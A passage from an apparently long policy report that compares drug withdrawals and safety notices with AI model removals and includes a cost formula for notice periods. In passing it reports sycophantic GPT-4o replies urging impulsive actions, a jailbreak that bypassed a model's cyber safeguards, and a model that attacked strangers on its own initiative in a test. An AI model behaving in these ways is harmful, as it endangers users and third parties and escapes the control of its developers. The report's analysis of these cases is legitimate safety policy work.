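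They also found that a warning aimed at one group of patients often reduced treatment in others. For example, the antidepressant warnings concerned people under 25, but Christine Lu and colleagues found that use among older adults also fell, to about 14 per cent below trend by the second year. The British pill warning may have had a similar effect. It concerned women already taking any of seven brands, but conceptions also rose among girls under 16, few of whom can have been using those brands.

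About a third of the studies in Dusetzina's review concerned antidepressants, so its general conclusions depend heavily on one unusual case. Most of the studies used insurance or pharmacy records, which show that a patient stopped taking a drug but not what the patient had understood.

Gigerenzer and his co-authors describe a review by Judith Covey in which 91 per cent of Danish family doctors would recommend a drug when they read its benefit as a relative reduction in risk, but only 63 per cent would when they read the same benefit as an absolute reduction. If wording sways doctors this much, a regulator can't count on them to correct a misleading headline for their patients.

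### Levothyrox

The French authorities had the opposite problem in 2017, because many patients didn't hear about a change to their medicine until they already felt ill. That March, the German company Merck replaced the old version of Levothyrox, its thyroid hormone tablet, with one meant to keep its strength for longer. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* reports that the hormone stayed the same, but mannitol and citric acid replaced lactose among the inactive ingredients.

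Merck and the French medicines agency, ANSM, relied on health professionals to tell patients taking Levothyrox. The professionals received about 400,000 letters, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, but ANSM had no means of writing to the patients themselves. Over the following year, the authorities received more than 31,000 reports of side effects. ANSM put this at 1.43 per cent of patients, which implies about 2.2 million users. Levothyrox accounted for most of the side effects that French patients reported across all drugs in 2017.

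In October 2017, France began temporarily importing the old formula under the name Euthyrox, along with other brands. Reports of symptoms then fell steeply. ANSM thought the new choices might be part of the reason. Even if they were, the drop doesn't establish what had caused the symptoms, because a patient who distrusts a tablet may feel better on another one whatever it contains.

The health minister set up an inquiry into how France informs people about medicines. Kierzek, Leo and colleagues (2018), in *Rapport sur l’amélioration de l’information des usagers et des professionnels de santé*, concluded that patients and professionals had plainly been ill-informed about the change of formula. They recommended that the authorities identify sensitive decisions in advance and communicate early and factually, without playing down what patients feel. They also wanted ANSM to be able to contact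 individual patients about a serious risk, and to send doctors urgent messages by email or text while limiting the number of alerts. In 2020 a French appeal court ordered Merck to pay €1,000 to each of more than 3,000 patients because it had not told them clearly enough that the formula had changed.

### Whether the formula or the news caused the symptoms

Patients who expect side effects are more likely to feel them, even from an inactive tablet, which doctors call the nocebo effect. An earlier change of thyroid tablet in New Zealand looks like a strong example. *The Nocebo Effect* reports that the maker changed the tablets' colour, size and taste but not the hormone. Reports of side effects went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, so the yearly rate rose about 2,000-fold.

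ANSM's findings fit this explanation. Patients on the new Levothyrox reported the same kinds of symptoms as patients on the old formula, but far more often. The agency's laboratories found nothing wrong with the tablets, and it could not identify a cause or a group at special risk. Patients on the replacement brands, including the old formula, also reported similar symptoms.

*Advancing drug safety and mitigating health concerns* notes that a slight change in the amount of hormone in a thyroid tablet can noticeably alter its effect, and that switching between formulas is a known difficulty. In 2019 Didier Concordet and colleagues reanalysed Merck's trial comparing two versions of its thyroid tablet. On average, volunteers absorbed the same amount of hormone from each version, but for more than half of them, the individual difference fell outside the range that regulators accept for the average.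 Critics replied that a person can absorb different amounts from identical tablets on different days, so the trial could not show that the formula caused these individual differences.

Israel provides better evidence that expectation did not cause all the symptoms. When the composition of its main thyroid tablet changed in 2011, doctors began seeing patients with underactive or overactive thyroids, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. The doctors didn't know about the change, so they didn't connect these cases to it. Patients might have noticed a different tablet, but there had not yet been a public alarm to make them expect particular symptoms. Expectation can make people tired, but it is much less likely to push their hormone levels out of range.

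Some of the French surge may also have come from increased reporting. Tiredness and headaches are common among people with thyroid disease, and few would report them to a regulator without publicity. The most likely explanation combines all three causes, with a minority of patients needing a new dose and many others noticing, feeling or reporting more symptoms because of the publicity. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed. To find out, researchers would have had to switch some patients without telling them which version they were taking, and measure their hormone levels.

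Notifying patients directly might itself have caused some nocebo symptoms. But patients would also have been told to get a blood test after the switch, which would have shown whose dose was now wrong.

### GPT-5 as a change of formula

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users were in a somewhat similar position to the Levothyrox patients. They opened the same app and found that it behaved differently. As in France, complaints spread quickly, and the company brought the old version back for some users.

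The comparison does not extend to what changed. Levothyrox kept its active ingredient, whereas GPT-5 was a new model, so a nocebo effect isn't needed to explain why it felt different. GPT-5 also had a real fault on its first day. Part of it was a system that chose between models, and Altman said that this part had broken for several hours and made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. By contrast, the French agency looked for a defect in the Levothyrox tablets and found none.

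Expectation could still have exaggerated the difference. A user who has just read that GPT-5 is cold may find coldness in an ordinary reply. Keeman and Keeman's tests found near-identical empathy scores, which is consistent with that. OpenAI could have tested this by showing volunteers unlabelled replies from both models over a few weeks and asking which they preferred. This would have been far easier than it would have been for Merck to test its tablets. OpenAI would still have had to tell users about the change, because people can miss a model even if they can't identify it in a blind test.

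### Five questions for an AI notice

A patient who hears that a drug is leaving the market needs to know what the hazard is, how likely it is, who is affected, what to do now and what would bring the drug back. The same questions apply to the main AI notices of 2025 and 2026:

| Notice | Hazard | Likelihood | Who is affected | What to do now | What would bring it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
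| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Flattery that could cause distress | No figure | ChatGPT users in general | Optional settings | No criteria; fixes in testing |
| Second rollback post, May 2025 | Mental health, over-reliance, risky behaviour | No figure | Especially people seeking personal advice | No advice | New tests before later updates |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | None given | None given | Users of the older models | Use GPT-5 | Nothing at first, then user protest |
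| GPT-4o retirement, January 2026 | None given | None given | The 0.1 per cent still choosing it daily | Choose a warmer style in a newer model | Nothing |
| US government letter, 12 June 2026 | National security, without details | None given | Foreign nationals | Anthropic needs a licence | A licence, without criteria |
| Anthropic's statement, 12 June 2026 | A narrow bypass that found minor flaws | Low, no figure | All customers | Use other Claude models | Clearing up a "misunderstanding" |
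| Anthropic's statement, 30 June 2026 | The same bypass, with one exploit | Over 99 per cent of attempts now blocked | Separate details for each group | Expect more blocked requests | Already restored, with a new filter |

None of these notices gave a figure for the risk per user, like the 30 clots in 100,000 women. OpenAI may not have had one, but even an estimate would have helped. Suppose the April 2025 update doubled the number of people whose crisis ChatGPT made worse in a given week, from 1 to 2 per 100,000. Each user's risk would rise by only 1 in 100,000, but among 500 million weekly users, that would mean 5,000 more people. Users need to know the added risk per person to decide whether to worry, but a company deciding whether to roll back an update needs the total.

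OpenAI described the hazard in more serious terms as the days went by. Its first post on the rollback called the update overly flattering and said that such behaviour could be unsettling. Days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions. It was unusually frank in disclosing that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch, and that OpenAI had gone ahead because the test users liked the update.

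Neither post advised people who had already acted on the model's responses. Those who had quit a job or stopped a medicine that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement needed a notice most. OpenAI could have used an in-app message to suggest that users reconsider any big decision they had discussed with ChatGPT since the rollout began on 24 April. The message might have needlessly alarmed some people, as the pill warning did, but seeking a second opinion seldom does harm.

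In the second post, OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to tell users about future updates, subtle or not. Three months later, it withdrew GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5.

The January 2026 notice gave users a date and suggested replacements, but it attributed the retirement only to low usage and better successors. The only number it gave measured the model's popularity, not its risk. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over deaths by then, and its lawyers would have had good reason to keep any hint of a safety motive out of the notice, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI thought the model was safe. The reason mattered to users because a devoted user could reasonably look for something similar elsewhere if OpenAI was only simplifying its product. If OpenAI was worried about the model's effect on such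 users, it should have told them.

The government's unpublished letter of 12 June 2026 was the least informative of the seven. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it, but the public had to learn its terms from Anthropic, the company it restricted. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally.

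Anthropic therefore had to explain an order it opposed. In its first statement, it made clear who would lose access and reassured customers that its other models would keep working, which may have limited the kind of spillover that Dusetzina and colleagues found. But much of the rest of the statement was an argument that the order was wrong. A customer who wanted to know whether Fable 5 was dangerous had only Anthropic's side, with no official account to compare it with. The Medicines Control Agency, by contrast, had not left it to the makers of the seven pills to inform everyone else.

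On 30 June Anthropic had more to report and gave the most useful notice of the seven. It described Amazon's findings and its own changes, and explained when each group would regain access and what users would see when the new filter blocked a request. It did not say which finding had persuaded the government to lift the controls, and the government never published a finding.

### A severity scale for safeguard bypasses

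Developers have no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is, so a company can consider a flaw minor while an official treats it as an emergency. To create a common vocabulary, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in early July 2026. It rates bypasses that help with hacking from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

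An assessor scores a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total sets the level. Assessors can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, for instance because a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it. If the bypass gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools provide, the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

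Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples of the highest and lowest jailbreak ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. Getting a model to reproduce a harmless database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0. Another of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before then would have scored highly, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

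Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. Helping to draft it doesn't commit them to using it, and Anthropic did not name OpenAI as one of the companies involved. Anthropic asked for criticism, but outside experts do not appear to have published a detailed critique.

The scale still has weaknesses. The first score can decide the whole rating, and it depends on which other tools the assessor chooses for comparison. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's bypass got Fable 5 to do, so the bypass would seem to rate CJS-0. Officials who doubted those tests would rate it higher, and the two sides would be back where they were on 12 June, but with different scores. The rule against lowering a score helps stop developers from playing down their own flaws, but not if the developer has already set the first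 score at zero. The FDA avoids this problem in drug recalls by assigning one of three hazard classes itself instead of leaving that to the maker.

The baseline also changes each time a developer releases a stronger model without good safeguards, so the same ability in every other model rates lower on the scale. That is the right way to judge whether removing one model would help. But if all the models improve together, every bypass could rate low while attacks become steadily more damaging. The scale would then be misleading in the opposite way from the pill headlines, because it would show a small difference between products when the risk they share is large.

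A rating also isn't enough to decide what to do. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the danger, but it has not tied any level to a suspension. A CJS rating might have made the letter to Anthropic easier to understand, but the letter would still have needed a reason why that rating justified cutting off every foreigner. The scale covers only hacking by people who get past a model's safeguards. It has no rating for a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions, or for a model that attacks strangers on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 did in the UK test.

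## A worked model for choosing between immediate removal and a phase-out

A severity rating measures how dangerous a product is while it stays available, but anyone choosing a notice period also has to count the harm of removing it. The formula below, made for this report as an illustration, adds both together. Its inputs are invented except those taken from a named drug.

### The formula

Suppose a developer or regulator has decided that a product must go and only has to choose how many days' notice, *T*, to give. The choice depends on five quantities:

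- *H*, the expected harm the product does on each day it stays available
- *s*, the share of that harm that substitutes would cause anyway
- *D*, the number of dependent users
- *w*₀, the harm to each of them if the product disappears without notice
- *τ* (tau), the number of days of notice that cuts this harm to about 37 per cent of *w*₀

The total cost of giving *T* days' notice is

*C*(*T*) = (1 − *s*) × *H* × *T* + *D* × *w*₀ × exp(−*T*/*τ*)

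The first part is the harm that immediate removal would have prevented, which grows by the same amount every day. The second part is the harm to dependent users. Giving them more notice reduces this harm, quickly at first and then more slowly.

One more day of notice adds (1 − *s*)*H* to the first part and takes (*Dw*₀/*τ*) × exp(−*T*/*τ*) off the second. It is worth extending the notice until the two are equal. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives the best notice period:

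*T*\* = *τ* × ln[*Dw*₀ / (*τ*(1 − *s*)*H*)]

An extra day of notice saves the most, *Dw*₀/*τ*, at the very start. If (1 − *s*)*H* is at least that large, even the first day of notice does more harm than good, and removal should be immediate.

Take 10,000 dependent users, with *w*₀ = 1 and *τ* = 30 days. One unit of harm is then what one user suffers from losing the product overnight. If the net harm of leaving it available, (1 − *s*)*H*, is 50 units a day, the best notice is about 57 days:

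| Notice | Harm from continued availability | Harm from losing the product | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 3,679 | 5,179 |
| 57 days | 2,850 | 1,496 | 4,346 |
| 90 days | 4,500 | 498 | 4,998 |
| 180 days | 9,000 | 25 | 9,025 |

Any notice period between one and three months gives a result within 20 per cent of the best, so the exact day matters little. If the net harm is 400 units a day, which is more than *Dw*₀/*τ* (333), it is best to give no notice. A month's notice would then cause 15,679 units of harm instead of 10,000.

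Slower adaptation by users justifies longer notice only up to a point. With a net harm of 50 a day, raising *τ* from 30 to 60 days lengthens the best notice to 72 days. At *τ* = 200 days, the best notice is zero, because users adapt so slowly that the product would do more harm during a notice period than the notice would prevent.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what a real decision implied. By the Bureau of Drugs' figures, phenformin killed between 4 and 60 people a month and had about 370,000 users. If *τ* was 30 days and the substitutes were harmless, the Secretary's 90 days was the best choice only if stopping overnight would have killed between about 80 and 1,200 patients. The lower number is conceivable, but 1,200 deaths, or about 1 user in 300, is hard to believe for a diabetes pill with alternatives. So if the Bureau's higher estimate was right, 90 days was probably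 too long. But doctors could start moving patients off the drug at once, so the decision is easier to defend than this calculation suggests.

### Three hypothetical AI models

The three models in the table are a companion chatbot that harms some of the users attached to it, a model that makes cyberattacks easier, and a work agent that sometimes destroys data. The unit of harm is months of serious distress for the chatbot, dollars for the cyber model, and lost working days for the agent.

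| | Companion chatbot | Cyber model | Work agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily harm, *H* | 1,000 | $2 million | 500 |
| Share substitutes would cause, *s* | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Net daily harm, (1 − *s*)*H* | 600 | $200,000 | 200 |
| Dependent users, *D* | 100,000 people | 3,000 security teams | 4,000 firms |
| Harm to each without notice, *w*₀ | 1 | $5,000 | 10 |
| *τ* | 30 days | 14 days | 45 days |
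| Immediate removal if net harm reaches | 3,333 | $1.07 million | 889 |
| Best notice | 51 days | 23 days | 67 days |

When to remove the chatbot depends almost entirely on *w*₀. Someone who thinks that most attached users would soon be better off without the chatbot might set *w*₀ at 0.1 instead of 1. The threshold then drops to 333, and the chatbot should be removed immediately. Two people who agree on how many crises it causes can therefore differ by seven weeks on when to remove it, because they value attachment differently.

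The cyber model's result depends mainly on *s*. At 0.9, attackers have other models nearly as good, and removal prevents little harm. If substitutes would cause only 20 per cent of the harm, the net harm is $1.6 million a day and removal should be immediate. Removal without notice becomes the better choice when *s* falls below about 0.46, which is why Anthropic's tests of weaker models mattered so much in June 2026. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a public end date might prompt attackers to use the model more while they can.

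Repairing the work agent would be better than removing it, whether immediately or through a phase-out. If a sandbox cut the agent's harm from 500 lost days to 50, withdrawing it would make things worse, because competing agents would still cause 300. If the developer can't repair the agent, a fallback prepared in advance would help. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the developer moves safety-critical customers first, either to less capable systems or to human operators. A fallback that halved *w*₀ would shorten the best notice period from 67 days to 36.

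### How restricting access changes the sum

A developer that restricts access can remove most of *H* while sparing the users who would lose most. In the cyber example with *s* at 0.2, immediate removal costs the security teams $15 million. Suppose 500 of them protect widely used software and would lose $20,000 each, while the other 2,500 would lose $2,000 each. Cutting off the 2,500 and the public immediately costs $5 million. If misuse through the 500 approved accounts is 2 per cent of the former net harm, or $32,000 a day, those teams should get about 43 days' notice. The total cost is about $6.8 million, less than half the $15 million cost of removing the model for everyone immediately.

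The saving comes from choosing the right users. Sweden restricted prescriptions of dextropropoxyphene, the opioid in co-proxamol, between 2000 and 2002. Corcoran and colleagues cite figures showing that sales then fell by 66 per cent and poisoning deaths by 62 per cent. Deaths fell roughly in line with sales, as we would expect if the rules had excluded safe and vulnerable patients at similar rates. Such a restriction shrinks *H* and *D* in the same proportion, so it reduces the total harm but does not change the best notice period.

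The formula also assumes that the approved users will eventually lose the product, which may be wrong for a drug like natalizumab. Supply should continue if the approved users' combined daily gain over the best alternative exceeds the remaining net harm.

### When nobody knows whether the hazard is real

So far the hazard has been certain. Let *p* be the chance that it is real, and *h* the net daily harm if it is. Leaving the product available until the evidence settles, after *M* days, has an expected cost of *p* × *h* × *M*. Removing it for good costs users *L* if it turns out to have been harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. A short suspension costs users *S*, and suppose that tests during it reveal the truth. Suspension then beats both acting and waiting when

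*S*/(*hM*) < *p* < 1 − *S*/*L*

With *h* = 400, *M* = 60 days, *L* = 10,000 and *S* = 2,000, suspension is best if the chance of a real hazard is between about 8 and 80 per cent. Below that range the product should stay available, and above it the product should go. Without the option of suspending, the regulator would have to switch from waiting to removal at 29 per cent, where a mistake in either direction is most expensive. (Charging *S* even when the hazard proves real is a little unfair to suspension, since users would have lost the product anyway.)

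A suspension is worth this much only if the tests succeed. When *p* is 29 per cent, suspending is worthwhile if the tests have at least a 28 per cent chance of settling the question, but when *p* is 10 per cent, that chance must be at least 83 per cent. If the developer could finish the same tests in ten days with the product still on sale, *M* would be 10 and suspension would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 50 per cent. A large enough hazard lowers the threshold. If *h* were 4,000 and the evidence took 60 days, a chance of less than 1 per cent would justify suspending. The government's best argument for its order against Fable 5 has this form, though it published no estimate of *p* or *h*.

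Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, treat withdrawal as a problem of learning over time. A product is either good or bad, and the regulator updates its estimate of the probability that the product is good as news arrives. It withdraws the product once that probability falls to a fixed threshold. Suppose a good product brings a benefit of 1 a day and a bad one does harm of 4 a day. If only today's benefit and harm mattered, the regulator should withdraw the product as soon as the probability dropped below 80 per cent. But it should wait somewhat longer, because withdrawal in their model is permanent and learning stops when sales do. Another month of sales might show that the product is good, and the regulator can still withdraw it afterwards.

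Both assumptions fit drugs fairly well but fit hosted AI models poorly, because a developer can restore a suspended model and test it while the public has no access. That removes much of the reason for waiting, although tests may not reproduce what real users do.

In the economists' model, a firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation or liability it never withdraws the product. Making the firm pay for all the damage a bad product does gives it the right incentive only if it also captures all the benefit of a good one. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the firm withdraw too early. A developer facing lawsuits over a useful AI model could also withdraw it too early.

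Research on consumer products treats recall similarly. Yao and Parlar (2019), in *Product recall timing optimization using dynamic programming*, derive thresholds from the number of items customers return and update the estimated defect rate as returns come in. *Optimal Decision Rules for Product Recalls* (2012) adds the risk that a public inspection reveals the fault before the company acts. In *Before It's Too Late* (2021), a profit-maximising manufacturer is more likely to consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early and when its margin is high relative to the recall's cost. Firms that would consider delaying also investigate less, and car industry data supported these predictions. The best recall date for a company can therefore be bad for its customers, who don't share its profit.

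Health economists use the expected value of information, which is how much new evidence is likely to improve a later decision. *Sequential Value-of-Information Assessment for Prospective Drug Safety Monitoring Using Claims Databases* (Patrick, Franklin and colleagues, 2013) proposed comparing this value for future patients with the harm to current patients while monitoring continues. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* applies similar reasoning to new treatments. It finds that the cost of reversing a decision reduces the value of adopting a treatment while still studying it, partly because that cost makes a reversal less likely to be worthwhile.

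*Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2024) tested such calculations on antibody drugs for patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Each time trial results came out, the researchers calculated whether to approve the drugs, reject them, authorise them while research continued or confine them to trials. In hindsight, following the calculations would have lost at most $2 billion in value, compared with up to $16 billion for the FDA's decisions. But the researchers also used a value-of-information analysis to define the right decision, which favours that method, and they studied approval, not withdrawal.

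### The AstraZeneca suspension

In March 2021 several European countries stopped giving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine while regulators examined reports of blood clots. In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) estimated how a pause would affect COVID-19 deaths in France and Italy. They simulated each country's epidemic a thousand times with vaccination and a thousand times without, assuming 100,000 doses a day. They estimated that stopping for good would have caused about 9,000 more deaths in Italy and 1,200 in France.

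The paper assumed that the vaccine caused every suspected clot case, about 6 per million doses, and that every case was fatal. This gave 0.6 deaths a day, or 300 over the 500 days needed to finish vaccinating. The paper describes the gap between the two risks as at least tenfold, but these figures give a thirtyfold gap for Italy and only a fourfold gap for France.

Shorter pauses caused fewer deaths. Doubling the daily doses afterwards, for as many days as the pause had lasted, prevented only about half of these deaths, because people infected during the pause had already infected others. *S* grew with each day of suspension, and part of that harm fell on people who weren't waiting for a vaccine.

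The simulation included neither the other vaccines nor age groups, so it could not be used to assess France's decision a few days later to resume vaccination only for people aged 55 and over.

### Published analyses of other drugs

Most analyses of withdrawn drugs calculate whether a drug did more good than harm, but don't cover how fast to remove it. They usually measure benefits and harms in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

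Lynd, Marra and colleagues (2010), in *A quantitative evaluation of the regulatory assessment of the benefits and risks*, compared a year on rofecoxib with a year on naproxen, using the data that American and Canadian expert panels had reviewed. Their main estimate favoured rofecoxib by 0.0002 QALYs per patient, less than two hours of full health. Rofecoxib did at least as well as naproxen in 94 per cent of simulations. The withdrawal could still have been right, since a one-year calculation leaves out harm from longer use. An average so close to zero can also hide large gains for patients prone to ulcers and large losses for those with weak hearts, which would be a reason to restrict the drug.

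The case for natalizumab looks much stronger on this measure. Dorsey, Thompson and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying the Risks and Benefits of Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, estimated that over two years the average patient would lose 0.001 QALYs to the brain infection PML and gain 0.033, or about 12 days, from fewer relapses and less disability. The infection rate later proved higher, but multiplying the loss by three or four to allow for this would still leave most of the gain.

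Estimates for rosiglitazone depend more on the evidence and the comparison. Cross, Veenstra and colleagues (2011), in *Can Modeling of Health Outcomes Facilitate Regulatory Decision Making*, used a diabetes simulation to assess the drug at two dates. On the data available when the FDA approved it in 1999, it gave patients 0.173 fewer QALYs than glyburide, an older pill. On data from 2007, the year of the heart-attack alarm, it gave 0.091 more. The team still thought the unresolved heart risk ruled the drug out as a first treatment.

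A European project, IMI PROTECT, compared metformin alone with metformin plus rosiglitazone and estimated a 99.8 per cent probability that metformin alone was better. Both results can be right, because a drug may be a reasonable alternative to another pill but a poor addition to it. That probability covers only the uncertainties that the team built into its model, however, and researchers still disagree about the underlying risk. Ahuja, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Regulatory Decision-Making for Postmarket Drug Safety*, examined the records of more than 320,000 US veterans with diabetes and found no link between rosiglitazone and the two side effects that had led to its boxed warning.

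The weights people give to different harms can also decide the result. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight methods to rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that left the European market in 2009 because of psychiatric side effects including suicide. With weights meant to represent the public, one method favoured the drug, and moderate changes in the weights did not change this result. With regulators' weights, small changes could reverse it. However, the weights meant to represent the public came from statisticians on the project, and the paper's four authors work for Sanofi, which made rimonabant.

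*Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* (Maro, Fryback and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to modeling the choice between measures. It simulates a flu pandemic in which a vaccine causes either rare seizures in children or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The regulator can do nothing, issue a warning, suspend vaccination for people at high risk or suspend it for everyone. Six physicians with experience on federal vaccine committees weighted the outcomes and gave about a quarter of the total weight to whether people would accept vaccines in later years.

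A warning, with or without a suspension for people at high risk, was usually the best option. Suspending vaccination for everyone was never best in the mild pandemic and only tied with other options in some months of the severe one. By the time the monitoring system detected the nerve disorder, most often six months after vaccination began, there was often little harm left to prevent. The decision then depended mainly on future trust, for which the team had only the six physicians' guesses. The physicians put the chance that doing nothing would reduce later demand for vaccines by a quarter at 38 per cent. The notice formula has no term for trust, although businesses may hesitate to build on a developer's next model if it has removed one without warning.

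### Where the formula fails

Regulators rarely know *H* or *w*₀. Lane notes in *How can evidence based medicine (EBM) methodology support drug withdrawals* that they use side-effect data when considering a withdrawal but do no further modelling of its benefits. The Bureau of Drugs' highest estimate of phenformin deaths was fifteen times its lowest. If *τ* is 30 days, an error that large changes the best notice period by 81 days.

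Underestimating the harm is worse than overestimating it. In the first example, suppose the developer gives 57 days' notice because it believes the net harm is 50 a day. If the true figure is 200, the wrong notice period raises total harm about 3,800 units above the minimum. If the true figure is 12.5, it raises it by about 600. A developer that thinks these two figures equally likely should use their average, 106, and give 34 days.

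*H* also falls during a phase-out, as it did with co-proxamol, because patients stop taking the drug and doctors stop prescribing it. If the net harm in the first example halved about every 62 days, the best notice period would lengthen from 57 days to 85.

The formula uses average daily harm, which describes a rare catastrophe poorly. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing 500,000 units of harm causes an average of 50 units a day, so the formula again gives 57 days' notice. Over that period there is a 0.6 per cent chance of a disaster fifty times as harmful as immediate removal. Anyone who wanted to keep that risk to 1 in 1,000 or less would have to limit the notice to ten days. For a model that might cause millions of deaths, nobody can estimate the daily probability well enough for even this limit to be much use.

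Adding up harms also ignores who bears them. Attached users and security teams chose the product, while the victims of a cyberattack did not. A regulator could give harm to third parties three times the weight, which would cut the notice in the first example from 57 days to 24. But the formula doesn't determine that weight, and a different regulator might choose ten.

The formula treats the people the product harms and the people who depend on it as separate groups. With a companion chatbot the groups may overlap, so one person counts towards *H* on every day the chatbot stays available and towards *D* on the day it is removed. More notice may ease that person's loss but prolong the harm. A developer would need to follow such users before and after a removal to learn which effect is larger. It might find that some need a long taper while others are safer losing access the same day.
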